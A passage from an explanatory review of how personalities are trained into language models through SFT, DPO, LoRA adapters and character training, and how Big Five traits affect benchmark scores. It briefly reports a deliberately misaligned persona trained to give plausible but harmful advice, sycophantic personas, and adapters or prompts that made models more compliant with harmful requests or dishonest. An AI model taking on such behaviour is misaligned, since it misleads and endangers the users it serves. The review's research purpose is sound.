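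Ji and colleagues acknowledge this. The experiment can still show the overall effect of adding a role at the start of a conversation with this particular simulated user, but not how much the role itself contributes by the fourth turn or whether its influence is fading. The simulated user may complicate this further, because its template includes the persona and is the same in both conditions. If its prompt mentions the cardiologist even when the assistant's doesn't, the simulated user's questions could reintroduce some of the role.

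The same caution applies to the finding that made-up details build up over a conversation. In the four Qwen models, non-fabrication scores dropped by 7 to 8 points between the first and second turns and never fully recovered. But each turn's score covers the whole conversation up to that point, so an invented citation in the first reply still lowers the score in the fifth. To isolate the role's effect, researchers could replay one fixed conversation with and without the role and compare only the next reply. Both versions would answer the same question, but at least one would be continuing from replies it might never have written.

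## Training a personality into the weights

A trained personality, unlike a prompted one, appears without any instruction. Researchers usually train it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) or both, and store the changes to the weights in a LoRA adapter.

### Supervised fine-tuning

Each training example in SFT pairs a request x with a response y in the intended voice, and training makes that response more probable. A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the loss (the number that training lowers) has one term for each token yₜ of the response:

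SFT loss = −Σ log P(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model gives a token after the request and the tokens before it.

Suppose a developer wants a friendlier coding assistant. A user writes "My code won't run," and the example response begins "Happy to help." Before fine-tuning, the model gives "Happy" a probability of 10%, because it would normally go straight to the problem. After "Happy", it gives "to" 90% and "help" 80%. The loss is the sum of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities, which is 2.30 + 0.11 + 0.22 = 2.63. If training raises the probability of "Happy" to 60% and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss falls to 0.84. The whole reduction comes from the first word, where the friendly reply differs from what the model would normally write.

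Developers can have the model write the training examples. In *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026), the base model first answers instructions under a system prompt that describes the trait, and an adapter then learns to give the same answers without the system prompt. Only the answer's tokens count towards the loss, so the model doesn't learn to imitate users. A lower loss doesn't guarantee a stronger personality, though. Of two adapters trained on the same pirate-style answers, the one with the higher loss stuck closer to the persona in new answers.

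The examples also have to show the trait. Rajput, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Drift in LLM Personality Induction*, fine-tuned five older models on essays that came with a Big Five profile, each trait marked high or low. The models' questionnaire answers became steadier, with 15 to 33% less variability, but the models didn't acquire the intended profiles. The best model matched only 3 of the 32 possible profiles, where chance would give 1, and that model had not been fine-tuned. DPO did no better than SFT. Rajput and colleagues conclude that free-form essays contain too few cues, which is plausible, since an extravert's essay may show little extraversion. The dialogues in *BIG5-CHAT* display the traits much more openly.

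### Direct preference optimization

SFT trains the model only on responses to copy, while DPO also includes responses to avoid. Each DPO training example pairs a preferred response with a rejected response to the same request. For the coding assistant, the preferred response might be "Happy to help. What error do you get?" and the rejected one "State the error."

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, proposed the method as a simpler alternative to reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that older approach, developers train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer. They then train the language model to earn a high reward without moving too far from where it started. Formally, the aim is to maximise

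average reward − β × KL(P, P_ref)

P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training. KL divergence measures how far the new model's probabilities have shifted from the reference model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that shift.

The best solution to this problem gives each response y a probability proportional to P_ref(y) × e^(r(y)/β), where r(y) is its reward. Rafailov and colleagues rearranged this to get the reward from the probabilities:

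r(y) = β log [P(y) ÷ P_ref(y)] + a constant

The constant is hard to compute, but it is the same for every response to a given request. In the standard Bradley–Terry model of choice, the probability that someone prefers response y⁺ to response y⁻ is σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The subtraction removes the constant and leaves a loss that needs no reward model:

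DPO loss = −log σ( β log [P(y⁺) ÷ P_ref(y⁺)] − β log [P(y⁻) ÷ P_ref(y⁻)] )

When the coding assistant's training starts, the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0 and the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose that after some training the friendly response is four times as likely as it was under the reference model and the curt one half as likely. The difference between the two logarithms is log 4 − log 0.5 = 2.08. With β = 1, the loss falls to 0.12, so training can reduce it only a little more. With β = 0.1, the loss is still 0.59, so training continues to make the friendly response more likely relative to the curt one. A small β therefore lets personality training move the model further from its reference.

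To bring the loss down to 0.12 with β = 0.1, training would have to increase the ratio of the friendly response's probability to the curt one's by a factor of about a billion. Small changes to each token's probability are enough, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If both responses had 100 tokens, each token in the friendly response would have to become about 11% more likely and each token in the curt one about 10% less likely.

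Each update gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses, so it can fall even while the friendly response becomes less likely, as long as the curt one drops faster. Some developers add a small SFT term on the preferred responses, which counteracts this.

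### LoRA adapters

SFT and DPO determine the direction in which the weights should change. They don't determine how many weights may change. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers, or matrices, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed leaving them all frozen. For a matrix W, training learns only two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W:

W′ = W + s·BA

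If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 64, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows, and together they hold about 524,000 weights, or 3% of the number in W. The scale s multiplies the whole change. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model.

An extraversion adapter for a 2×2 weight matrix might have a column B with entries 1 and 2, and a row A with entries 0.1 and 0.2. Their product BA then has rows (0.1, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.4). Setting s = 1 adds BA to the original weights, s = 0.5 adds half of it, and s = 0 restores the original model.

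Adapters take little storage space. In the 2021 tests, a full copy of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 took 350 gigabytes and an adapter took 35 megabytes, so a company could store a hundred adapted versions in 354 gigabytes instead of the 35 terabytes needed for a hundred full copies. *Beyond Persona Prompting* (2026), which conditions Llama 3 8B on Big Five profiles, trains about 14.4 million parameters, or 0.18% of the model. A developer can also merge an adapter into the weights, after which the model runs as fast as before.

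### Open Character Training

Character training means training a model toward a written description of its character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of the process, with code, data and trained models. They used three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) and eleven personas. Nine of the personas were sarcastic, humorous, remorseful, nonchalant, impulsive, sycophantic, mathematical, poetic and loving. The other two were "flourishing", which tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first, and misaligned, which gives harmful advice that sounds helpful.

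Each persona starts with a constitution, a handwritten list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous persona's constitution includes "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". Maiya and colleagues revised the wording after seeing how early models turned out.

The next step is DPO. The teacher, a larger model called GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of requests in character with the constitution in its system prompt, and these answers become the preferred responses. The student, which is the model being trained, supplies the rejected responses by answering the same requests without the constitution. Some requests come from a general collection, and others relate to particular statements in the constitution. Training uses β = 0.1, adapters of rank 64 and an SFT term on the preferred responses. The training examples leave out the constitution, so the student has to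 learn to stay in character without being prompted.

After DPO, the student generates its own data for a round of SFT, which Maiya and colleagues intended to fill in details of the character that the constitution leaves out. The student answers each of ten reflective prompts a thousand times, including a request for an encyclopedia-style biography of itself. The nonchalant Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The student also holds 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself, half of them on any subject. Two copies of a sarcastic model discussed watching paint dry in great detail. Maiya and colleagues found that the conversations were far more varied than the self-descriptions, and that this variety improved the model's writing after training.

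The training mostly changes the model's manner. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama declines in one short sentence. The sarcastic version also declines, but first suggests that the user must be planning to become the next Arnold Schwarzenegger.

#### Comparison with prompts and steering

To avoid relying on models' descriptions of themselves, Maiya and colleagues gave each model two one-word traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and told it to adopt one without saying which. A judge model then guessed the choice from the reply. After 25,000 replies, they ranked about 150 traits with Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. Training on the loving constitution made the three models' rankings more alike, raising their average rank correlation from 0.44 to 0.87. Traits opposed to the constitution also fell in the rankings, even though the constitutions mention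 only desired behaviour.

They then compared the trained characters with the same characters produced by a system prompt or by activation steering. When the user told the model to drop its persona, prompted models often returned to their usual assistant manner. Steering held up in Llama and Gemma but did poorly in Qwen. Training did best on average, and the SFT stage after DPO improved the results further.

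The judge also picked the more coherent of two in-character replies. The table shows how often the fully trained model won.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| DPO stage alone | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The result for Gemma against a prompt is close to a tie, given its standard error of 6.2 points. The other results may be less decisive than they look, because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the responses that the trained models learned from and may have favoured a style like its own. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge this risk and recommend human raters. The system prompt may not have been a strong competitor either. It tells the assistant that it has a "deep desire" to express its core traits, which seems likely to encourage overacting. A calmer prompt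 might produce a smaller difference.

#### Effects on test scores

Maiya and colleagues checked general ability in three of the eleven personas, using five multiple-choice tests. The table gives accuracy on two of them, MMLU and TruthfulQA. The TruthfulQA questions are designed to draw out common misconceptions.

| Model | Test | Original | Flourishing | Loving | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
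| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 67.4% | 64.1% | 65.3% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | TruthfulQA | 45.9% | 42.9% | 45.4% | 34.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | MMLU | 74.1% | 74.2% | 74.4% | 73.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 54.7% | 47.9% | 47.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | MMLU | 60.6% | 59.5% | 59.2% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | TruthfulQA | 43.9% | 44.5% | 46.6% | 35.8% |

They conclude that only the misaligned persona caused notable losses. Those losses are partly by design, since its constitution prescribes plausible but misleading advice and its training examples therefore contain wrong answers. But the conclusion doesn't account for Qwen's loss of about 7 points on TruthfulQA with each of the two well-meaning personas, several times the standard error of 1.2. The MMLU scores also have standard errors above 3 points, so a loss of two or three points could easily go unnoticed.

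Qwen also gained more than 10 points on WinoGrande, a test of working out what an ambiguous word refers to. A loving character shouldn't improve that skill, so the training probably changed how Qwen handles the test's format. The same change could explain part of the drop on TruthfulQA. Overall, the two benign characters seem to have done little harm to these small models' scores on most tests. Nobody tested the impulsive persona, which jumps to conclusions and would have been a harder case.

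Lambert (2025), who co-wrote the paper, says in *Opening the black box of character training* that imprinting a character is easy, but making training data that match the developer's intentions is difficult. Lambert also found Qwen's existing personality harder to change than Llama's or Gemma's.

*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) also supports this. Its teacher is the same model as the student, but with the constitution in its context. On Gemma 4 31B, the best constitution brought the student's choices between risky options close to the teacher's. On Qwen3.5 9B, no constitution made much difference on one of the three main sets of choices. Size could explain the different results, since the Gemma model is more than three times as large.

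### Adapters that turn a trait up or down

An adapter is a set of numbers added to a model's weights, so a developer could in principle train one for each trait and combine them. In *Persona Cartography*, Baines and colleagues (2026) tested whether adding adapters together changes a model's personality in the way the sum would predict. They trained ten adapters, one to amplify and one to suppress each Big Five trait, for six models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

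They used the Open Character Training process with a simpler constitution, which describes a model as high or low on one trait and unremarkable on the other four. They also had the teacher write both responses in each DPO pair. If the student writes one of them, the responses also differ in length, vocabulary and anything else that separates the two models, and the student can learn those differences through DPO too. The adapters had less effect on traits they weren't meant to change when the teacher wrote both responses.

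Baines and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B with the TRAIT questionnaire, a judge model's ratings of free text, and tests of knowledge, mathematics and truthfulness. They tested most of the other models only with TRAIT and MMLU. Each of the ten Llama adapters changed its own trait the most but also shifted the others somewhat. Test scores fell little or not at all. Replacing the teacher model, GLM 4.5 Air, with DeepSeek-V3.2 produced essentially the same behaviour. An adapter cut from rank 64 to rank 1 still had a strong effect on its trait, so changing a personality may take far fewer parameters than researchers usually train.

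#### Scaling and inversion

Increasing an adapter's scale mostly strengthened the trait step by step. Setting the scale to −1 reversed the effect, so an adapter that amplified extraversion suppressed it instead.

In eight-turn conversations about an unsolvable puzzle, Gemma 3 27B tends to write increasingly desperate replies, including pleas for help in capital letters. The neuroticism suppressor reduced its expressions of frustration, and the amplifier increased them. Inverting the amplifier had much the same effect as using the suppressor, as expected from the arithmetic.

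#### Adding two adapters

To combine adapters, a developer multiplies each change by its own scale and adds the results to the original weights:

W′ = W + s₁·B₁A₁ + s₂·B₂A₂

Suppose a developer wants a model that is much more outgoing and slightly calmer. The table uses the tiny extraversion adapter from above at full strength and an invented neuroticism suppressor at half strength. Each of the four columns shows one weight of the matrix.

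| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Extraversion amplifier × 1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.4 |
| Neuroticism suppressor × 0.5 | −0.1 | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| **Combined model** | **1.0** | **0.8** | **0.4** | **2.2** |

The two adapters cancel out on the first weight and reinforce each other on the second and third. Their changes to the weights add exactly, but their effects on behaviour may not, because a model's output doesn't change in proportion to its weights.

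Baines and colleagues combined two adapters in Llama 3.1 8B, one to suppress conscientiousness and one to amplify extraversion. The score for each of these traits was close to its score when its adapter was used alone, but the effects on openness, agreeableness and neuroticism were harder to predict.

Combining adapters can also reduce performance. When Baines and colleagues applied five adapters at once to Llama 3.1 8B, one per trait at random scales, MMLU accuracy tended to fall as the sum of the scales rose. A noticeable loss was unlikely up to a total of about 2 and much more likely above that, though this depended on which adapters were combined. A total of 2 allows two traits at full strength or all five at 0.4. Larger models lost much less accuracy, so they may tolerate stronger combinations.

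*Personality in weight space*, a project page from September 2026, reports less encouraging results for mixing traits. It covers 134 trait adapters for Qwen3.5-4B. In ten mixtures of trait directions, behaviour differed from the additive prediction by about half the size of the predicted effect. Directions that reinforced each other combined well, but opposing ones did not. This evidence is weak because the page has no named author and covers only one small model, but it is consistent with the caveat in *Persona Cartography* that its adapters combine only "approximately additively".

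#### Fifteen turns of conversation

An adapter acts on every token, however long the conversation gets. Baines and colleagues tried to lower Llama's openness for 15 turns with a system prompt, an adapter, and activation capping, a form of steering that keeps activations within a set limit. The system prompt lowered openness at first, but the model drifted back to its usual level. The effects of the adapter and capping held steady, and the text was slightly more coherent with the adapter.

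This is an advantage for training, but the test was small, with about 20 conversations per method on one model and one trait. The three methods also did not start with equally strong effects, so the experiment can show that the prompt's effect faded, but not how a stronger prompt would have performed.

#### Harmful requests and agreeableness

Lowering agreeableness in Llama 3.1 8B made the model comply with more harmful requests, although one might expect a less agreeable assistant to refuse more often. This may be because the constitution defined agreeableness to include altruism and concern for others as well as trust and compliance. Suppressing the trait would weaken the model's concern for others along with its willingness to please.

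Raising agreeableness made the model comply less often with disguised harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse more harmless ones. Adding the conscientiousness amplifier led to fewer harmful replies with few extra refusals, which neither adapter achieved alone. Developers who change a trait to adjust tone should therefore test refusals as well.

#### A control that was not neutral

Baines and colleagues also trained a control adapter, using a constitution that told the model not to be high or low on any of the five traits. If the training process had no effect of its own, this adapter should have changed nothing. But when users insisted that a correct answer was wrong, the adapter changed how often Llama apologised by almost as much as the agreeableness amplifier did. It also changed how much frustration Gemma expressed.

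The cause could be the instruction to be average, as with the "medium" prompts that Fitz and colleagues warn against, or something else in the training process. A statistical comparison of the Llama adapters' weights gives some support to the second explanation, because all ten trait adapters had shifted the model in a common direction. Attempts to adjust for this shift also removed the trait, so the two are hard to separate. At the least, researchers who compare a trained model only with the original will attribute some effects of the training process to the trait. Comparing it with a control adapter as well would help.

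#### Beyond the Big Five

The traits that best describe people may not best describe models. Baines and colleagues had Llama hold 2,500 conversations and answer 72 either-or questions after each. A factor analysis of the answers gave four traits: tone, initiative, didacticism (a tendency to lecture) and epistemic caution (care about what the model claims to know). An adapter trained to amplify initiative did so, while one trained to suppress it had a weaker effect. Both also lowered epistemic caution, so these traits can't be adjusted entirely separately either.

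The researchers also tried the method on a model whose training text ended before 1930. The original process failed because the model had no exposure to AI assistants or multiple-choice questions. After they rewrote the constitution and the requests in the language of the time, only some of the adapters worked. Character training seems to depend on concepts the model already has.

### Character training at the large laboratories

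The companies behind the leading chatbots have described how they train personality only in outline. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* collects the main public statements. Anthropic introduced character training with Claude 3 to give the model traits such as curiosity, open-mindedness and thoughtfulness. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, explained the steps in a podcast interview. Researchers write descriptions of the traits, some short and some detailed. The model then generates user requests relevant to a trait, writes several responses, and ranks them by how well they fit the trait.

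Askell compared this to "Claude's training in its own character", because the data come from the model and not from people. Anthropic's researchers still do a lot of work, closely checking how each trait changes the model's behaviour. Both Anthropic's version and the open version use a written description and better and worse responses. In Anthropic's version the model ranks its own responses, whereas Maiya and colleagues create the contrast by giving the constitution to only one of two models.

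In 2024, OpenAI published its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Maiya and colleagues report that OpenAI trains its models to follow it, but neither company has disclosed the full process. Lambert says much of the work is filtering and generating data, including removing stock phrases such as "Certainly". Companies make many small changes over time that barely show up on ordinary benchmarks. As of mid-2026, outsiders didn't know the main trade-offs, such as how much character training improves users' ratings or what its drawbacks are. The same techniques can produce undesirable traits, and Lambert believes companies also use them to make models seductive and sycophantic.

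A more recent method comes from a team that includes an Anthropic researcher. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on a constitution with five rules. Two were to be honest and to avoid harm, and another was to prefer six particular cheeses, which made it easy to see whether the training had worked. They first trained the model on synthetic documents that describe the rules in various settings, then used SFT on answers it had given with the constitution in context. Finally, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to questions against the constitution, and training reinforced the answers with high grades.

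By the end, the model almost always chose the listed cheeses, which it had rarely done before. Its scores for scientific knowledge and instruction-following fell after the first stage but had nearly recovered by the last. So a longer process can instil a character with little loss of ability, at least on those two tests. However, Khursheed and colleagues found that later training that rewards behaviour the constitution forbids can override the character.

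## Big Five traits and test scores

Khursheed and colleagues trained a model to prefer certain cheeses, and it kept most of its test scores. That preference has little to do with solving problems, and a trait such as conscientiousness might affect scores more. How a model acquires the trait could also affect them, and several studies have varied both the trait and the method.

### Building BIG5-CHAT

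To make the BIG5-CHAT dialogues, Li and colleagues started with 846,304 Facebook posts labelled with their writers' Big Five scores. For each trait, they trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to finish posts in the style of the highest-scoring or lowest-scoring third. Its completions sounded like Facebook posts ("rusted root at the lilac festival") but worked poorly as conversation.

They therefore let the small models nudge a larger one, Llama 3 70B, as it wrote. Before a language model chooses a token, it gives every candidate a raw score called a logit. Li and colleagues added the two models' scores:

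combined logit = large model's logit + 0.5 × small model's logit

Suppose the large model gives "Sure" and "Fine" a score of 2 each, while the small extraverted model gives them 3 and 1. The combined scores are 3.5 and 2.5. If these were the only two candidates, the probability of "Sure" would rise from 50% to 73%.

The large model wrote replies for 10,000 everyday scenes, one high and one low in each of the five traits, for a total of 100,000 dialogues. In one scene, Sharif says he was glad to help a friend out of a tough spot. The highly conscientious friend suggests reviewing what happened to avoid it next time. The disagreeable one replies, "Save it, Sharif. I don't need your sympathy or your help." The paper's title describes the data as "human-grounded", but the grounding is indirect. People wrote the posts used to train the small models, while Llama wrote the dialogues and the scenes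 came from GPT-3.5.

Two graduate students compared 200 BIG5-CHAT replies with replies that Llama 3 70B wrote from a trait prompt alone. They judged the BIG5-CHAT reply more realistic in 48% of the comparisons, the prompted reply more realistic in 10%, and the rest a tie.

Li and colleagues then used the dialogues to train LoRA adapters for both sizes of Llama 3, some with SFT and some with DPO. In the DPO pairs, the rejected reply shows the opposite level of the same trait. They mainly compared the trained models with models given only a one-line prompt, such as "You are a person with high openness." However, the trained models also received a line naming the trait and its level during the tests, so the comparison can't show what training does alone.

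Li and colleagues prompted or trained a 70B model to be high or low on a trait, then tested it with the Big Five Inventory. When the target was high, the model averaged 5.0 with either method. When the target was low, it averaged 1.6 with the prompt, 1.3 after SFT and 1.4 after DPO, so training did slightly better. A longer prompt full of trait adjectives did best, averaging 5.0 for high targets and 1.0 for low ones. Li and colleagues discount that result because many of the adjectives also appear in the questionnaire, which is a fair objection.

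### Which traits went with better scores

The same models took eight tests of mathematics, common sense, social reasoning, truthfulness and general knowledge. For each trait, the table gives the 70B model's average score at the high level minus its average score at the low level, in percentage points.

| Trait | Prompt | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | +0.8 | +1.4 | −0.9 |
| Conscientiousness | +5.2 | +3.4 | +8.9 |
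| Extraversion | +1.7 | −1.1 | −11.7 |
| Agreeableness | +2.9 | +3.0 | −3.4 |
| Neuroticism | −12.1 | −2.2 | −19.7 |

Li and colleagues conclude that models reason better with high conscientiousness and agreeableness and with low extraversion and neuroticism. Only the results for conscientiousness and neuroticism support this under all three methods. Models scored slightly better with high extraversion under prompting, and worse with high agreeableness under DPO. The differences after SFT are also small relative to the averages' standard errors of about 1.3 points.

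Some of the large differences under DPO probably have little to do with reasoning. After DPO for high extraversion, the model scored only 23.2% on CommonsenseQA, where guessing among the five options would score about 20%. The low-extraversion version scored 70.8%. But the extraverted model still solved 88.9% of the word problems in GSM8K, a mathematics test, and scored 76.4% on PIQA, another test of everyday knowledge. Training therefore more likely changed how the model responds to a list of lettered options than removed its common sense.

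SFT seems to make the model smarter because of the same test, CommonsenseQA. The original 70B model averaged 53.0%, and the SFT versions averaged about 58.4%. But the original scored just 27.0% on CommonsenseQA, while the SFT versions scored between 66% and 79%. Without that test, the average is 56.2% both before and after SFT. This suggests that SFT can train a personality into a model of this size with almost no loss in performance, but it isn't evidence of better reasoning.

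The 8B model complicates the picture further. The table shows GSM8K scores for neuroticism, which had the largest effect in the 70B model.

| Model and method | High neuroticism | Low neuroticism | Original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, prompt | 26.0% | 89.4% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, SFT | 76.0% | 87.3% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 70B, DPO | 15.2% | 91.0% | 80.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, prompt | 24.1% | 31.9% | 64.7% |
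| Llama 3 8B, SFT | 20.1% | 53.3% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, DPO | 71.9% | 3.0% | 64.7% |

Training the 70B model with DPO to be anxious made it fail at word problems, while training it to be calm made it excel. The same method and kind of data had the opposite effects on the 8B model. SFT also did much more harm to the 8B model than to the 70B model. After SFT, every 8B version except the calm one scored about 20% or less on GSM8K.

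### Likeness to human findings

Li and colleagues review psychological research on people, which finds that conscientious students make fewer mistakes because they are diligent, and that anxiety interferes with thinking. It also suggests that extraverts may do worse at tasks that need quiet, solitary work. Li and colleagues say their 70B results mostly follow this pattern, and they take this as a sign that their method captures something deep about personality.

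The likeness has at least two possible explanations. One is that the cause is the same in models and people. A model given an anxious personality might spend its reply on worries instead of working through the steps, much as an anxious student loses track of a problem. The other explanation is imitation. Text about nervous or careless people describes them making mistakes, so a model told to write as such a person might make mistakes because they fit the character.

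The 70B results favour imitation, or at least count against the trait itself as the cause. When given high neuroticism, the model scored 5.0 out of 5 for the trait on the Big Five Inventory under all three methods, but its GSM8K score was 26.0% with a prompt, 76.0% after SFT and 15.2% after DPO. If neuroticism impaired reasoning, all three versions should have scored about equally badly. The reversal in the 8B model also counts against the trait as the cause, since there is no obvious reason why neuroticism would improve a smaller model's reasoning.

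Openness fits neither explanation well. Open people tend to do better on tests of mental ability, and plenty of text describes them as clever, but openness made almost no difference to the 70B model's scores. It would help to check whether the anxious model's replies contain more worrying and fewer steps. Another useful test would be a prompt describing a fictional world in which nervous people are the best mathematicians. If imitation explains the effect of anxiety, the effect should disappear under that prompt.

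Errors made in character still matter to a developer, but the remedy depends on their cause. If the model is playing a role, an instruction to keep the personality out of its calculations might restore its score, whereas a real loss of ability would need different training.

### Trait prompts on capability and safety tests

Fitz and colleagues used trait prompts that are stronger than a single line, with "extremely" before every adjective. Their tests included MMLU, TruthfulQA and ETHICS, a multiple-choice test of moral judgement. Another test measured whether the model gives way when its answer to a factual question is rejected. They mainly discuss results for GPT-4.1, Llama 3 70B and Llama 4 Maverick.

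Conscientiousness had the largest effect. Raising it improved scores on the part of ETHICS about duties by 3.5 percentage points in GPT-4.1 and 6.9 in Llama 3, but Llama 4's score fell slightly. Lowering conscientiousness reduced safety test scores by 20 to 40 points in all three models, and MMLU scores fell too.

High extraversion hardly changed MMLU scores but lowered TruthfulQA scores by 4.6 points in GPT-4.1, 6.8 in Llama 4 and 9.4 in Llama 3. Fitz and colleagues suggest that this is because extraverts care more about making an impression, but that explanation is speculative. High neuroticism lowered Llama 3's score for everyday moral judgement by 10.5 points and affected GPT-4.1's much less.

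The clearest single result for agreeableness comes from the medium level, which raised Llama 4's TruthfulQA score by 9.2 points while its MMLU score fell by 0.9. High openness seems to have been harmless, since Fitz and colleagues recommend it for default prompts, along with high conscientiousness and medium levels of agreeableness and extraversion.

The wording of the prompts makes these results less surprising. The low-conscientiousness prompt tells the model to be "extremely negligent, and extremely careless". The low-agreeableness prompt includes "extremely immoral" and "extremely dishonest", and the high-openness prompt includes "extremely intelligent" and "extremely analytical". A model told to be immoral and dishonest is following instructions when it gives immoral answers on an ethics test, so this result is weak evidence that agreeableness as a trait protects a model's ethics. It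 does matter for security, because anyone who can write the system prompt can produce the same behavior.

Fitz and colleagues checked the effect of conscientiousness by varying the tone of the prompt, the order of the adjectives and the randomness of the model's output. These are the average scores across the variations:

| Measure | High conscientiousness | Low conscientiousness |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 86.2% | 82.2% |
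| TruthfulQA | 79.9% | 66.5% |
| ETHICS, everyday morality | 69.2% | 54.9% |
| First answer correct, before the challenge | 82.9% | 75.6% |
| Answer changed when challenged | 29.3% | 76.1% |

The effect remains after rewording, though the differences of 13 or 14 points on TruthfulQA and ETHICS are well below the 20 to 40 points in the main results. The biggest change is in the last row, where a careless persona abandoned its answers far more often. This would make an assistant unreliable even when its first answer was right.

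The size of the MMLU loss is less certain, because Fitz and colleagues report two different figures for it. Their table gives a difference of 4 points and a Cohen's d (the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores) of 0.95. Their text gives averages of 84.6% and 70.0%, a difference of almost 15 points, and a d of 1.78. Either d would usually count as a large effect, but a 15-point loss would matter much more to a developer than a 4-point loss.

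The same doubt arises from a prompt that combined low agreeableness, low conscientiousness and high neuroticism to imitate the dark triad (manipulativeness, narcissism and psychopathy). It lowered scores on everyday moral judgement by 26.4 points in GPT-4.1 and 22.0 in Llama 3, but lowered MMLU scores by less than 3 points. If low conscientiousness alone causes a substantial loss of knowledge, adding two more undesirable traits is unlikely to restore it. Perhaps the extra adjectives weakened the instruction to be careless.

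Fitz and colleagues conclude that personality can change safety scores without changing capability. Their results for the combined prompt and for extraversion support this, but they acknowledge that low conscientiousness is an exception. They also count lower WMDP scores as safety losses. WMDP tests knowledge useful for biological, chemical and cyber attacks, so a model that scores lower is arguably safer, or at least less useful to an attacker.

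### Prompting, LoRA and steering compared

*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three methods on Gemma 2 2B and two of them on Llama 3 8B. The first, prompting with examples, gives the model sample answers for all five traits, then a question with an instruction to adopt one trait "strongly and clearly". The second trains a separate rank-64 LoRA adapter for each trait, using only answers that show a high level of that trait.

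The third is activation steering, which they tried only on Gemma. It needs low-trait answers as well, so they had GPT-4.1 Mini write an opposite for every high-trait answer. They then searched for the best layer and strength for each trait, and layer 15 was best for four of the five. The openness vector overlapped with the one for conscientiousness, so they kept only the clearest examples of openness and added a second vector pointing from conscientiousness to openness.

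A classifier scored how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 1. To see what else had changed, Handa and colleagues used three tests:

- 350 MMLU questions, 50 from each of seven subjects
- 53 of the easiest tasks in GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants
- the ambiguous questions in BBQ, a test of social bias

An ambiguous BBQ question might mention a grandfather and a grandson and ask which was bad with computers, without giving any evidence. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A positive score means the model's wrong answers tend to follow the stereotype, a negative score means they tend to go against it, and zero means they show no tendency in either direction.

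The table shows the change in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, from the same method's own baseline.

| Model and method | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism | Openness | Conscientiousness | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, examples | −6 | −7 | −8 | −7 | −7 | −7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, LoRA | 0 | −13 | −15 | −9 | +1 | −7 |
| Gemma 2 2B, steering | −14 | −45 | −25 | −3 | −43 | −26 |
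| Llama 3 8B, examples | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 | −4 | −2 |
| Llama 3 8B, LoRA | −1 | −3 | −1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

In the second row, Gemma with LoRA, the agreeableness adapter raised the trait score by 0.97, almost the whole scale. MMLU accuracy fell by 13 points, or about 46 fewer correct answers out of 350. GAIA accuracy fell by 8 points, but only about 4 tasks out of 53. The BBQ score fell by 6.0, which is hard to interpret without the starting score, because a drop from 6 to 0 would mean the model lost its bias, while a drop from 0 to -6 would mean it acquired a bias against the stereotype.

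The neuroticism adapter lowered the MMLU score by 15 points and the openness adapter lowered it by 9, while the extraversion and conscientiousness adapters did not lower it. These differences are hard to reconcile with the paper's explanation that a personality stored in the weights takes up space the model needs for its other abilities. All five adapters have the same rank and went through the same training, so if space were the problem, all five should have lowered the score. The content of the training examples seems a likelier cause.

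### Whether fine-tuning costs capability

Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning gives the strongest personality but reduces capability, while prompting reduces it only slightly. The Gemma results give this some support. On MMLU, fine-tuning with LoRA lowered scores more than prompting did for three of the five traits. On GAIA, LoRA lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, whereas prompting raised it by 6 to 9.

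The average loss on MMLU, however, is 7 points for both methods. On GAIA, the examples helped by almost the same amount whichever trait the model adopted, which suggests that the gain came from something about the longer prompt and not from personality.

The Llama 3 8B results don't support the conclusion. MMLU scores changed by almost nothing under both methods, and LoRA did slightly better than prompting on GAIA. The largest GAIA gain with LoRA was 4 points, or two tasks. Handa and colleagues ran each test only once, so differences this small mean very little.

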